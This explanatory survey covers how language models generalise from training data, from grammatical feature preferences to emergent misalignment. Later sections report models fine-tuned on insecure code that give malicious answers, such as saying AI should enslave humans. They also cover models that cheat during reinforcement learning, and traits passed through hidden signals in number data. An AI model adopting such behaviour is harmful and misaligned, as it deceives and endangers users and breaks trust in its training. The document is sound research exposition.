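Researchers can't tell from a language model's weights how hard it is for the model to use a grammatical feature, so they fine-tune the model on ambiguous examples and see which feature it follows. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used this method in *Learning Which Features Matter* to find out how much text a model needs before it prefers grammatical features to superficial ones. They pretrained versions of RoBERTa, a transformer that learns by filling in missing words, on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion words from Wikipedia and self-published books. They also tested the public version of RoBERTa, which they estimated had trained on about 30 billion words.

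Each of their 20 tasks paired one of four grammatical features with one of five surface features. In one task, every training sentence labelled 1 had a main verb in the "-ing" form and contained the word "the", while sentences labelled 0 had neither property. Spotting an "-ing" word isn't enough to detect the grammatical feature, since "Cats who eat mice are purring" has it and "Cats who are eating mice purr" does not. The test sentences had one feature without the other and followed different templates from the training sentences.

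The researchers first checked that each model could learn each feature separately. Most could, though models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words did poorly on two of the four grammatical features. But when the features conflicted, models pretrained on up to a billion words mostly followed the surface feature. Only the public model followed the grammatical feature with some regularity, and it still often followed the surface feature.

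Warstadt and colleagues also replaced a small share of the fine-tuning examples with counterexamples, in which the label followed grammar and contradicted the surface feature. Models with more pretraining needed fewer of them:

| Words of pretraining | Share of counterexamples at which grammar overtakes the surface feature |
|---|---|
| 1 million | not fully even at 1% |
| 10 million or 100 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
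| 1 billion | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| about 30 billion | already under way at 0% |

The results also depended on which features were paired. Most models ignored sentence length even without counterexamples, but they strongly favoured a rule based on whether the sentence was in title case. The public model usually ignored the word "the", even when its presence predicted the label perfectly.

Current models train on far more text than any of these models did, so the thresholds are mainly of historical interest. The distinction between detecting a feature and preferring it still matters. The number of words may not be what changed the preference, because the public model had also trained on news and web pages, which the others had not.

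### Amount or variety?

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, varied the amount and the diversity of training data separately. They trained small networks from scratch on artificial sequences that each began with an example of the pattern ABA or ABB. The sequences used arbitrary symbols, but an equivalent input in everyday words might be "fig pen fig, cup jar", where the right answer is "cup", completing ABA. For "fig pen pen, cup jar", the right answer is "jar", completing ABB.

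In some training sets, every word appeared only in role A or only in role B. A network could then tell which pattern applied by recognising the third word, without comparing it with the first two. At test time the researchers swapped the roles, so this shortcut indicated the wrong pattern. Networks trained on these sets with a vocabulary of 100 words failed the test. Networks with a larger vocabulary passed it, although the shortcut had worked just as well on their training data. Presumably a larger vocabulary gives a network more word roles to learn but makes comparing words no harder.

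Li and Webb also replaced the network's internal representation of one role with its representation of the other, and counted how often the network switched to the other pattern's answer. With 2 million training sequences for each vocabulary size, it switched 0 per cent of the time for 50 words, 5 per cent for 100 and nearly always for 500 or more. Training on ten patterns instead of two raised the figure for 100 words from 5 to 95 per cent. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the network almost never switched after training on 200 different sequences, but always did after 100,000.

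The networks with 100 words and two patterns already answered correctly on new sequences of the ordinary kind, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the difference. Much longer training produced the same internal roles in the small-vocabulary networks. A network without attention depended on variety in the same way as the transformer, though it took about twice as many steps to learn the task.

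These results make it plausible that varied text helps pretraining produce a preference for grammar. They don't establish it, because each network learned only one simple task, and the amount and variety of ordinary text tend to increase together.

### Extractability and evidence

Warstadt and colleagues' models could detect most grammatical features well before they preferred them. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) measured how easily a model can extract a feature, not just whether it can. They trained classifiers on one feature at a time, starting from the pretrained model, and used them to estimate each feature's description length, much as Marty and colleagues later did for coloured digits. A feature with a shorter description is more *extractable*.

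They also measured the evidence against the spurious feature, which is the share of fine-tuning examples that have the spurious feature without the core feature. In one task, models had to judge whether sentences containing words such as "ever" were grammatical. "No student who was wrong ever resigned" is grammatical, but "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" is not. The core feature is whether a negative word is in the right structural position, and the spurious feature is whether the sentence contains a negative word at all.

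For 20 such pairs of features, Lovering and colleagues varied the share of counterexamples from 0 to 50 per cent and recorded the lowest share at which the fine-tuned model became almost perfect. Models needed fewer counterexamples when the core feature was more extractable relative to the spurious one. The rank correlation between relative extractability and the share needed, which would be −1 if one ranking exactly reversed the other, was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the core feature was easier to extract than the spurious one, models used it even without counterexamples.

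This would explain why many of McCoy and colleagues' BERT models relied on shared words and ignored word order. Of the training pairs with shared words, 90 per cent were labelled as the second sentence following from the first, and the other 10 per cent were counterexamples. Other researchers had recovered who did what to whom from BERT's internal activity with over 90 per cent accuracy. BERT therefore had the information it needed, and the training examples favoured using it, but shared words are probably much easier to detect.

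Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that a feature's extractability causes a model to use it. Showing this would require changing extractability before fine-tuning and observing the effect. Training their classifiers also adjusted all the pretrained model's weights, so their measure of extractability reflects both what pretraining had stored and how readily the model learns the feature in isolation.

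Their test for natural sentences was also incomplete because it included no sentences with only the core feature. The sentences had both features, neither feature or only the spurious one, so a model that requires both features would pass. Testing only red circles has the same problem.

Pretraining can also make a useful feature harder to extract. Hermann and Lampinen warn that it may suppress features needed for a later task, and Lovering and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning may not bring out a feature that is still hard to extract after pretraining.

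### Fine-tuning with rewards

Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, tested whether extractability also matters when language models are fine-tuned by reinforcement learning. They used GPT-2 to continue film reviews, and a second language model scored how positive each continuation was. In one task, a rating came before the review, and GPT-2 earned more reward for a positive continuation if the rating was above 6 out of 10 and for a negative one otherwise. The spurious feature was the word "review" in front of the rating.

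Without counterexamples in training, models scored higher on prompts where the features conflicted if the core feature was relatively easy to extract. When the core feature was harder to extract, models needed more counterexamples to do well on prompts with only the spurious feature. Counterexamples had to make up 1 per cent of the training data for a task about the words "film" and "movie", 5 per cent for the rating task and 50 per cent for a task about counting spaces.

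Cruz and colleagues also tested prompts with only the core feature. More counterexamples clearly helped in the rating task, but in most of the other tasks they didn't reliably lead the model to the intended rule. Some models may have learned to respond positively only when both features were present. In the counting task, a large share of counterexamples made the model do badly even on prompts with both features, perhaps because it had learned to write negative text whatever the prompt.

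The bias towards extractable features therefore seems to extend to reinforcement learning, at least in GPT-2 with one spurious feature at a time. The researchers excluded runs in which the model failed on prompts with neither feature, so the results apply only to training that broadly worked.

### Ambiguous prompts

When a language model learns a task from examples in its prompt, several features may fit those examples equally well. If the model prefers one of them, that preference must come from its earlier training or from how the prompt presents the task. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues tested for such preferences in January 2023 with two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, the original davinci and text-davinci-002, which had also been trained to follow instructions.

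Each prompt contained 16 examples labelled 0 or 1. In one case, the examples labelled 1 were positive film reviews and those labelled 0 were negative restaurant reviews, so the labels could stand for sentiment or topic. The researchers then tested the model on reviews where sentiment and topic implied different labels, such as positive restaurant reviews. They repeated this with other features and three other tasks: detecting toxic comments, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and answering yes-or-no questions about a passage. Each result was an average over three sets of prompts on 1,200 test examples.

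Both davinci and text-davinci-002 strongly preferred sentiment to most competing features, including length, final punctuation and the presence of a word such as "food". Neither showed a clear preference between toxicity and features such as the religion or gender that a comment mentioned. Because there were only two possible labels, an even split there could mean that the model used both features or neither. On the tasks with two texts, davinci tended to follow shallow features such as shared words, while text-davinci-002 followed the relation that the data set was designed to test. Instruction training may explain this difference, but the two models also differed in their pretraining data.

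Si and colleagues then tried four ways to steer the models towards a chosen feature. They replaced 0 and 1 with meaningful labels such as "short" and "long", added an instruction, added an explanation to each example, or replaced half of the examples with ones whose labels fitted only the chosen feature. The table shows how often the models followed features such as length, punctuation and topic when the researchers steered them towards those features instead of the usual task, averaged over all the data sets.

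| Change to the prompt | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| meaningful labels | 62.5% | 54.9% |
| instruction | 44.5% | 54.7% |
| explanations | 61.2% | 64.3% |
| half the examples settle the question | 65.5% | 51.6% |

The averages combine very different results for different features. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, meaningful labels raised text-davinci-002's use of genre (government documents or fiction) from 28.7 to 95.5 per cent, but lowered its use of sentence length from 27.3 to 22.8 per cent. Steering worked best when the model already leaned towards the chosen feature or had no strong preference. No method consistently made text-davinci-002 follow a feature it was strongly biased against.

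The last row is the most surprising because text-davinci-002 followed the chosen feature only about half the time, even though eight of the 16 examples contradicted the usual feature. A learner that fitted its examples would have abandoned the usual feature. Si and colleagues suggest that models partly use the examples to recognise a familiar task, instead of working out the relation between inputs and labels afresh. That would explain why the word "fiction" could have more effect than eight informative examples. Both models are several generations old, so these percentages may not describe current ones.

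### Learning from a prompt and learning by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning and prompting can lead the same pretrained model to generalise differently. This is hard to study in natural language because a model may have seen the test sentences or similar ones. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by using invented formal languages. In one, a grammar combines short blocks such as "31" and "123" into larger blocks, and those into whole strings. The researchers gave 18 open models (0.5 to 13 billion parameters) strings from this language, either as fine-tuning data or in a prompt. They then measured whether each model gave new valid strings a higher probability than strings with a single error. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

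Every model scored above 0.99 after fine-tuning on enough examples. When models were prompted with up to 32 examples instead, average scores for model families ranged from 0.59 to 0.78. Fine-tuning usually scored higher than prompting on new strings from the same language, even with the same number of examples. This advantage didn't carry over to languages the researchers made by changing the grammar one rule at a time. On those, the two methods did about equally well, and both coped only with the language closest to the original.

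To compare the two methods' inductive biases, Ghosh and colleagues checked whether the same test strings were hard to predict with both. The correlation was positive but below 0.8, and it tended to fall as the number of examples grew. This measure is rough, since a string can be hard for two learners for different reasons, but it suggests that the methods generalise from the examples in increasingly different ways as they learn the language better.

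They also kept the grammar and changed only its symbols, from digits to Latin letters or to symbols that had barely occurred in pretraining. Fine-tuning worked well with all three sets of symbols. Learning from the prompt was much more sensitive to the choice of symbols, and worked worst with the rare ones. A learner that followed only the abstract grammar would do equally well with any symbols, so what the model had learned about particular symbols in pretraining must have affected how well it learned from the prompt.

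### Does success on one test carry over to another?

All of these experiments measure preferences between particular features on particular tests. It would be convenient if a model that passed one such test could be expected to pass others. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, checked this for the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They fine-tuned models from two families, OPT and OLMo2, on small samples from one data set and tested them on seven others. These are some of the average accuracies for the largest models after fine-tuning on 128 examples from SNLI, where guessing would give 50 per cent:

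| Test set | OPT, 30 billion parameters | OLMo2, 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (new examples) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| HANS | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |

OPT and OLMo2 score about equally well on MNLI. OPT is much better on SciTail, which uses science questions, and OLMo2 is much better on PAWS, which uses pairs of sentences that share most of their words. Testing OPT only on MNLI would not reveal that it performs at about chance on PAWS.

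Boglioni and colleagues also tested each model repeatedly during fine-tuning. Because progress on the training task tends to raise all scores, they used the model's accuracy on that task to predict its score on each outside test. They then checked whether a model that did better than predicted on one outside test also did so on another. The same two tests could be positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another, with no steady pattern by model size or training set.

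Some of this inconsistency may be noise. OPT's scores on PAWS stayed close to chance, and small changes near chance are poor evidence of what a model has learned. The study also covers only one kind of task and averages three runs for each model. But the gaps in the table are too large to dismiss, and they fit Warstadt and colleagues' finding that the same models could ignore sentence length and still rely on title case. So evidence that pretraining has made a model prefer one core feature to one spurious feature is weak evidence about any other pair of features.

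## Why can fine-tuning on a narrow task change a language model's behaviour in general?

Suppose developers fine-tune a language model on programming requests paired with code that contains security holes. The rule "write insecure code when someone asks for a program" fits every example, and so does the broader rule "behave badly". Only the narrow rule depends on a particular feature of the input, whether the request is for code. Every training request has that feature, so the examples don't determine which rule the model should learn. Questions about other subjects provide a conflict test, because only the broad rule predicts bad behaviour there.

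### The insecure code experiment

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) ran this test on GPT-4o in *Emergent Misalignment*. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment again and adds new ones. The training set had 6,000 programming tasks, each answered only with code that contained a vulnerability and no comment to warn the user. After fine-tuning, the model wrote insecure code for more than 80 per cent of new programming tasks.

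The researchers also asked the fine-tuned model eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. An unmodified copy of GPT-4o scored each answer for harm and coherence, and the researchers discarded the incoherent ones. The fine-tuned model gave *misaligned* (harmful or malicious) answers 20 per cent of the time, while the original model never did. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans, and others praised Nazi ideology. The rate was about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

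The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*. It resembles the case of the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin, but they consider the two distinct because the language model's bad behaviour doesn't serve any particular goal.

Training on secure answers to the same requests had no such effect, so programming data alone wasn't responsible. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did so, but they didn't become malicious in general. The most informative control kept the insecure code and changed only the requests, so that the user asked for vulnerabilities, for example to teach a security class, and the broad misalignment disappeared.

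The code was the same in both cases, so it can't explain the broad effect by itself. Betley and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the intent behind the answers. Slipping a security hole into an unsuspecting user's program looks malicious, while giving an insecure program to a teacher who asked for one is helpful. The rule "do what the user asks" also fits the teacher examples, and the original model already largely followed it.

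The effect also occurs without code. The researchers told GPT-4o to be evil and misaligned and had it continue number sequences. They then deleted the instruction and trained another copy on the 14,927 sequences, which often contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. This copy also gave misaligned answers, most often when the questions had the same format as the training prompts. Similarly, the models trained on insecure code gave more misaligned answers when they had to write their answers as Python strings. Other researchers have produced emergent misalignment, at rates of up to 40 per cent, by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless recommendations about extreme sports.

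The effect doesn't seem to depend on fine-tuning undoing the safety training that commercial models receive after pretraining. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a version of the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B that had only been pretrained. Because it answered every question with code, they embedded the questions in the source code of a web application. The model gave misaligned answers at a high rate after training on insecure code, but not after training on secure code. The exact rates are doubtful, because an answer such as a script that displays "join my cult" is both insecure code and a misaligned reply.

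### Old names for birds

Harmless training data can have equally broad effects. In *Weird Generalization* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which a user asked for a species of bird and the assistant answered with a nineteenth-century name that is no longer used. When asked how many states the US has, the fine-tuned model answered 38, which was correct from 1876 to 1889. It also cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

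Other training data produced similar results. A model trained to use the German names of cities that are now in Poland or the Czech Republic behaved as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s. Another model, trained to name only Israeli foods when asked for a dish, gave partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions. In this model, features related to Israel in general became more active, but not those related to Israeli food.

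These experiments help distinguish broad generalisation from misalignment. Damage to a model's safety training might explain why it starts to praise dictators, but not why it answers as if the US had 38 states.

### Why the broad rule may be easier to learn

A simple example shows how training can favour a broad rule over a narrow one that fits the data equally well. Suppose a model's tendency to behave badly is a weighted sum of two inputs. The first is always 3 and represents a general tendency that pretraining has made easy to adjust. The second is 1 for programming requests and 0 for everything else. Every fine-tuning example is a programming request with a target of 1.

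Starting from zero, gradient descent ends with weights of 0.3 and 0.1. The model then scores 1 on programming requests and 0.9 on everything else. Weights of 0 and 1 would confine the bad behaviour to programming and fit the examples just as well, but the sum of their squares is ten times as large. If the training set also included ordinary questions with a target of 0, only weights of 0 and 1 would fit.

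Soligo, Turner and colleagues argued in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026) that the broad solution is also easier for language models to learn. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues write in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that this argument was based on measures of how efficient and how stable each solution is. Betley, Cocola and colleagues describe a related finding that, in models trained on malicious medical advice, the narrow solutions needed larger parameter changes than the broad ones to reach the same performance on the training data.

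If so, ordinary training should rarely end at the narrow solution. Zhang and colleagues looked for exceptions by training a Qwen model on risky financial advice, using several schedules for raising and lowering the step size. No run behaved much better on general questions than another run with a similar or higher training loss. This is modest evidence, because they tested the schedules on only one data set and none of the schedules specifically favoured a narrow solution.

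The cost of the narrow solution explains why training avoids it but not why it costs more. Betley, Cocola and colleagues offer a possible reason for the bird names, in Bayesian terms:

probability of a behaviour after training ∝ probability of the examples given that behaviour × prior probability of the behaviour.

The 208 examples could come from a modern assistant, a nineteenth-century speaker, or a modern assistant who turns into a nineteenth-century speaker only when asked about birds. If the first would give an archaic name one time in ten and the other two always would, the examples are 10<sup>208</sup> times as probable under either of the other two as under the first. The examples are equally probable under those two, so which of them is more likely depends only on their prior probabilities.

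The researchers suggest that this prior comes from pretraining. The pretraining text contains many nineteenth-century speakers, but presumably none who speak that way only when naming birds. The general persona is therefore already available to the model, like an extractable grammatical feature. Fine-tuning was also brief and used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, so it probably couldn't add much new. The researchers present this as speculation and point out that explaining a result afterwards is easier than predicting it.

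### Choosing a character

In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah, of the AI company Anthropic, turn this idea into a general account of assistants. They propose that pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many characters, because predicting text requires predicting what its authors and characters would say. Later training selects and refines one of these, the helpful assistant. In their account, training on a prompt and answer makes the assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that prompt, so one can predict how the model will generalise by asking what sort of character that is.

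This explains well the control in which the user asks for insecure code. Suppose a malicious assistant is ten times as likely as an honest one to give insecure code to someone who didn't ask for it. Six independent examples would then multiply the odds that the assistant is malicious by a million. If the user asks for the code, both assistants are about equally likely to supply it, so even 6,000 examples would leave the odds about the same. The same reasoning applies to the bird names.

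Wang and others, cited by Marks and colleagues, found an internal feature in GPT-4o that became more active after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. Strengthening this feature made the model more misaligned, and weakening it made the model less so. The feature was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text, as we would expect if fine-tuning selects characters that the model already knows.

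The account is less useful for predicting which character training will select. A malicious programmer would write insecure code, but so would a careless one, and a sarcastic assistant might give bad medical advice. Someone has to judge how likely each character was before training, which is easy to do after seeing the result. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete the account is.

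### Similarity to the training prompts

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers can largely predict how far the bad behaviour will spread by examining the model before fine-tuning. They averaged the activity in its middle layers across the training prompts, then measured how far the activity for other prompts was from this average. They used one minus the cosine similarity as the distance (cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated).

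The other prompts were 822 real user requests that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. GPT-5.4 scored the fine-tuned models' answers from 0 to 100 for how evil they were. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the average rank correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and its answer's score was −0.73, so prompts closer to the training data tended to get more evil answers. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was −0.07.

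This fits what kernels imply about how training spreads to new inputs, although the distance between activations isn't the kernel itself.

The figure of −0.73 should be treated with some caution because Li and colleagues averaged the scores within groups of up to 20 prompts at similar distances, and for each model they report the layer that gave the best correlation. For the three data sets of bad advice, but not for insecure code, prompts that left more freedom in how to answer were also closer to the training data, which could explain part of the correlation. Zhang and colleagues predicted scores for individual questions from the activity before fine-tuning, and explained 20 to 50 per cent of the variation.

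Distance also fails to predict the effect of small changes in wording. Adding a random token (a word or part of a word) to the end of a question hardly changes its meaning, but it could change the answers greatly. Across the four models that Li and colleagues examined, the average spread of scores between versions of the same question ranged from 51 to 74 points, and distance predicted almost none of it.

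### Which results separate the explanations?

If fine-tuning replaced the assistant with an evil character, the model should behave much like one instructed to be evil. Li and colleagues compared the two, and also tested a model with eight examples of evil answers in its prompt. The table shows the rank correlation between distance from the insecure code data and how evil the answers were.

| How the model became evil | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Olmo-3.1-32B | Gemma-3-27B | Average |
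|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fine-tuning on insecure code | −0.86 | −0.64 | −0.65 | −0.84 | −0.75 |
| instruction to be evil | −0.08 | −0.28 | −0.66 | +0.69 | −0.08 |
| eight examples in the prompt | +0.23 | 0.00 | +0.77 | +0.72 | +0.43 |

Only fine-tuning gave a clear negative correlation with distance in every model. This counts against a complete change of character, as does GPT-4o giving misaligned answers only 20 per cent of the time. This evidence counts less against the persona selection model, which allows training to make a character more probable without making it certain. A prompt that resembles the training data might then bring out the new character more often. But that account gives no reason to expect such a strong relationship with distance.

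The format of the data also matters more than the persona account would suggest. Li and colleagues changed the format of training sets while keeping their content, for example by turning bad medical advice about donating blood into a programming function that returns the same advice. On average, this reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5 per cent. Someone who hides dangerous medical advice in a program is presumably no kinder than someone who gives it in conversation, so the persona should be much the same. But the rewritten examples are less like the evaluation questions, which are conversational.

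Studies disagree on whether all these models learn one general feature for bad behaviour. In 2025 Soligo and colleagues compared a model's internal activity during misaligned and aligned answers, and reported that the difference pointed in nearly the same direction whichever data had caused the misalignment. Li and colleagues found this only for data in similar formats. In Olmo, the directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but the similarity between those from medical advice and insecure code was −0.04.

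They also removed these directions from the Olmo model trained on medical advice. Removing its own direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 per cent, but removing the direction found in the insecure code model increased them to 15.3 per cent. So a model may have several ways to behave badly, and a feature that controls misalignment in one fine-tuned model may not control it in another.

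Distance is also an incomplete explanation, because it is calculated from the prompts alone. The secure and insecure training sets contain the same requests, so any given question is equally far from both, yet only the insecure set causes misalignment. Distance can help predict where a change in behaviour will appear, but the answers in the training data determine what the change is. Zhang and colleagues similarly expect the training answers to set the direction of the change and the overlap between prompts to set how much of it reaches a new question.

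The three explanations therefore conflict less than they first appear to. The persona account best explains why training on archaic bird names leads a model to answer that the United States has 38 states, and why the broad effect disappears when users in the training data ask for insecure code. The change doesn't stay within birds or code because narrow solutions are less efficient, and it is uneven because it depends on similarity to the training data. None of the three explanations yet predicts, from a new data set alone, both what a model will learn and how widely it will apply it.

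### Traits that pass through unrelated data

For insecure code and bird names, people can see afterwards what connects the training data with the new behaviour. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, describe cases where no connection is visible. They instructed one model, the teacher, to prefer owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They then removed incorrectly formatted outputs and trained a second model, the student, on the rest. Both models started from GPT-4.1 nano.

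When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose the owl more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent before training. Numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect. The researchers call the effect *subliminal learning*. They also found it with other animals and with trees, and when the teacher wrote short programs instead of numbers.

Misalignment can spread in the same way. The researchers fine-tuned a GPT-4.1 teacher on insecure code, had it generate numbers and removed 34 with bad associations, including 666. After training on the rest, the student gave misaligned answers to neutral questions about 10 per cent of the time, roughly ten times the rate for students of aligned teachers. The researchers also had the teacher write out solutions to school mathematics problems, and kept only correct ones with no sign of misalignment. About 8 per cent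 of the answers from the student trained on these were misaligned, compared with less than 1 per cent for the controls.

Two results suggest that the numbers don't contain a hidden message about owls that any reader could decode. Putting the numbers in a model's prompt instead of training on them had no effect. The trait also failed to pass between models with different starting parameters, though it did pass between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly started from the same parameters.

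Cloud and colleagues prove that for any neural network, a small enough training step on the teacher's outputs can't move the student away from the teacher. With squared error, the main idea takes two lines. Let Δ<sub>T</sub> be the change that made the teacher out of the starting model. Let *J* be the table of rates at which the outputs on the number prompts change with each parameter. If the change is small, the teacher's outputs on these prompts differ from the student's by *J*Δ<sub>T</sub>. The student's first step towards the teacher's outputs is then

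Δ<sub>S</sub> = η*J*<sup>T</sup>*J*Δ<sub>T</sub>.

The dot product of the two changes is

Δ<sub>T</sub> · Δ<sub>S</sub> = η|*J*Δ<sub>T</sub>|²,

which can't be negative. It is zero only if the teacher's change made no difference to its outputs on the number prompts. Otherwise the student moves partly in the teacher's direction, whatever the prompts are about. If the teacher and student start from different parameters, each has its own *J*, and the result can have either sign. The proof covers only one small step, whereas fine-tuning takes many, but it explains why a shared starting point matters.

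For this student, learning about numbers and learning about owls are related because they involve some of the same parameters, even though a person would see no similarity between the two subjects. This limits how much developers can achieve by filtering training data for harmful content. The bird names show the same limit, because a filter could pass every example without making a mistake. Betley, Cocola and colleagues also trained a model on 90 facts that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. No single fact was harmful or identified him, but the model took on his persona and became broadly misaligned.

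### Does the usual test count too much?

Most measurements of emergent misalignment rely on another language model to judge the answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the rate changes substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, or when researchers move the threshold for counting an answer as misaligned. When Li and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's scores with their own for 200 answers, the rank correlation was 0.60, which is adequate for averages but means that the scores disagree on many individual answers. The usual test also doesn't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. A model may give dangerous medical advice simply because it has become worse at medicine.

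Some answers may also be too close to the training task to show broad generalisation. If a model trained on risky financial advice tells someone who needs money quickly to gamble, it has hardly gone beyond its training. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* proposes excluding some cases based on how much generalisation they involve. Betley and colleagues faced a similar problem when their pretrained-only model put destructive computer commands into otherwise harmless answers. They didn't count these as emergent misalignment, and filtered them out with a stricter coherence threshold.

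Fine-tuning may also do some damage whatever the data contain. Zhang and colleagues trained models on human-written answers to chemistry questions from a public website. Both the most downvoted and the most upvoted answers caused broad misalignment, though the upvoted ones caused less. Comparing a model trained on the downvoted answers only with the original model would therefore overstate the effect of bad answers, because some of the misalignment came from fine-tuning on chemistry.

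*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a difference in length between good and bad examples largely explained why a few good examples seemed to restore a misaligned model almost immediately. This rapid recovery could be misread as evidence that the misalignment was shallow. Once the researchers had equalised the lengths, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. They conclude that the effect is much more brittle than earlier work implied.

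These criticisms make any single percentage hard to interpret, including the 20 per cent for GPT-4o. They matter less for comparisons that use the same judge and questions throughout. An overly strict judge or a general loss of ability wouldn't obviously explain why training on insecure code has a broad effect when the user hasn't asked for insecure code, but no similar effect when the user has. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* includes such comparisons in its benchmark, which pairs each harmful data set with a matched harmless one and reports ability and coherence alongside misalignment.

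### Changing which feature training teaches

The control with the teacher's request suggests a remedy called *inoculation prompting*. Developers who know that their training data contain an unwanted trait can add an instruction to display that trait during training and remove the instruction afterwards. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that this reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent in models that had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning.

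Marks and colleagues compare instructing a model to behave badly during training with praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which doesn't teach the child to be a bully. According to Riché and colleagues, if the instruction already makes the model behave badly, training on the examples puts little pressure on it to learn bad behaviour.

The method works poorly when an instruction can't bring out the trait, for example because the model refuses. It can also suppress wanted traits along with unwanted ones. In reinforcement learning, it can lead the model to try more of the unwanted strategies. The model may also learn to misbehave whenever the prompt looks like the one used in training. Riché and colleagues found that unwanted traits could return when a later prompt shared keywords or sentence structure with the inoculation prompt. Even an instruction not to be malicious could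 bring misalignment back. In such cases the model has replaced one unwanted rule with a narrower one that an ordinary test would miss.

*Inoculation adapters* replace the instruction with a small set of extra weights. The developers first train these weights to produce only the unwanted trait. They then attach them to the model, freeze them, train a second set on the actual task, and discard the first set. Suppose the frozen weights add 0.9 to the earlier small model's tendency to behave badly on every prompt. The second set then only has to add the remaining 0.1 for programming requests, so its weights end at 0.03 and 0.01. Without the frozen weights, the model scores 0.09 on ordinary questions instead of 0.9.

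In one experiment, the researchers trained a small Qwen model on reckless advice about extreme sports that they had translated into French. They wanted the model to learn to answer in French without becoming misaligned. They had trained the inoculation adapter on different data, ordinary conversations rewritten to be badly misaligned. The adapter reduced misalignment more than inoculation prompting did, and the model used French about as often.

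In another experiment, all the training answers were in French, encoded with a cipher that the model didn't know and that no instruction could make it use. Ordinary fine-tuning began to teach the model encoded French. With an inoculation adapter for the cipher, the model learned to write French without reliably learning the cipher, even though the training data contained no unencoded French.

The adapter has to carry the right trait. Random weights of the same overall size made no difference, and an adapter trained on an unrelated trait helped much less. The persona account can explain these results if the adapter already makes the model play the bad character, so that training on the examples doesn't need to change it further. But the text contains no request that would make the behaviour innocent, so reduced training pressure seems the more direct explanation. The training loss also started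 lower with the adapter attached, which supports this explanation.

Across nine such experiments, the basic adapter strongly suppressed unwanted traits but preserved less of the wanted trait than inoculation prompting did. Two variants that adjust the adapter's strength for each input preserved more of the wanted trait but suppressed the unwanted traits less. The differences varied so much between experiments that Riché and colleagues are unsure how large the advantage over earlier methods is. In three experiments, they looked for prompts that bring back the unwanted trait. The basic adapter introduced none, while one of the variants introduced several. An automated search for harmful prompts also found no new weakness in models trained with the basic adapter, though the researchers treat this result as weak evidence.

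## Do the philosophical arguments about similarity hold for trained networks?

Goodman's and Kripke's arguments show that any finite set of examples fits rules that disagree about new cases. The further claim that nothing else settles which rule a learner follows is false for a trained network, because the data, architecture, starting weights and training program together fix the finished weights, and these fix the network's output for every input it can take. Goodman didn't make this further claim, since he thought that practice selects the predicates people project. But his arguments may still apply to how training selects features.

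### Counting every possible labelling

In the 1990s David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer put the point about examples into mathematical form, in results known as the no-free-lunch theorems. The red squares labelled A and blue circles labelled B illustrate the idea. Whatever method a learner uses, it must label the red circle and the blue square in one of four ways, and any of those four could be correct. The table shows how many of the two new items the learner gets right in each case.

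| Learner gives A to items that are | Truth: red | Truth: square | Truth: red and square | Truth: red or square | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| square | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| red and square | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| red or square | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

If every labelling counts equally, any learner gets an average of one out of two unseen items right, the same as tossing a coin. This includes perverse methods, such as always choosing the rule that did worst on held-out examples. With more items, the average accuracy on unseen items is still one half.

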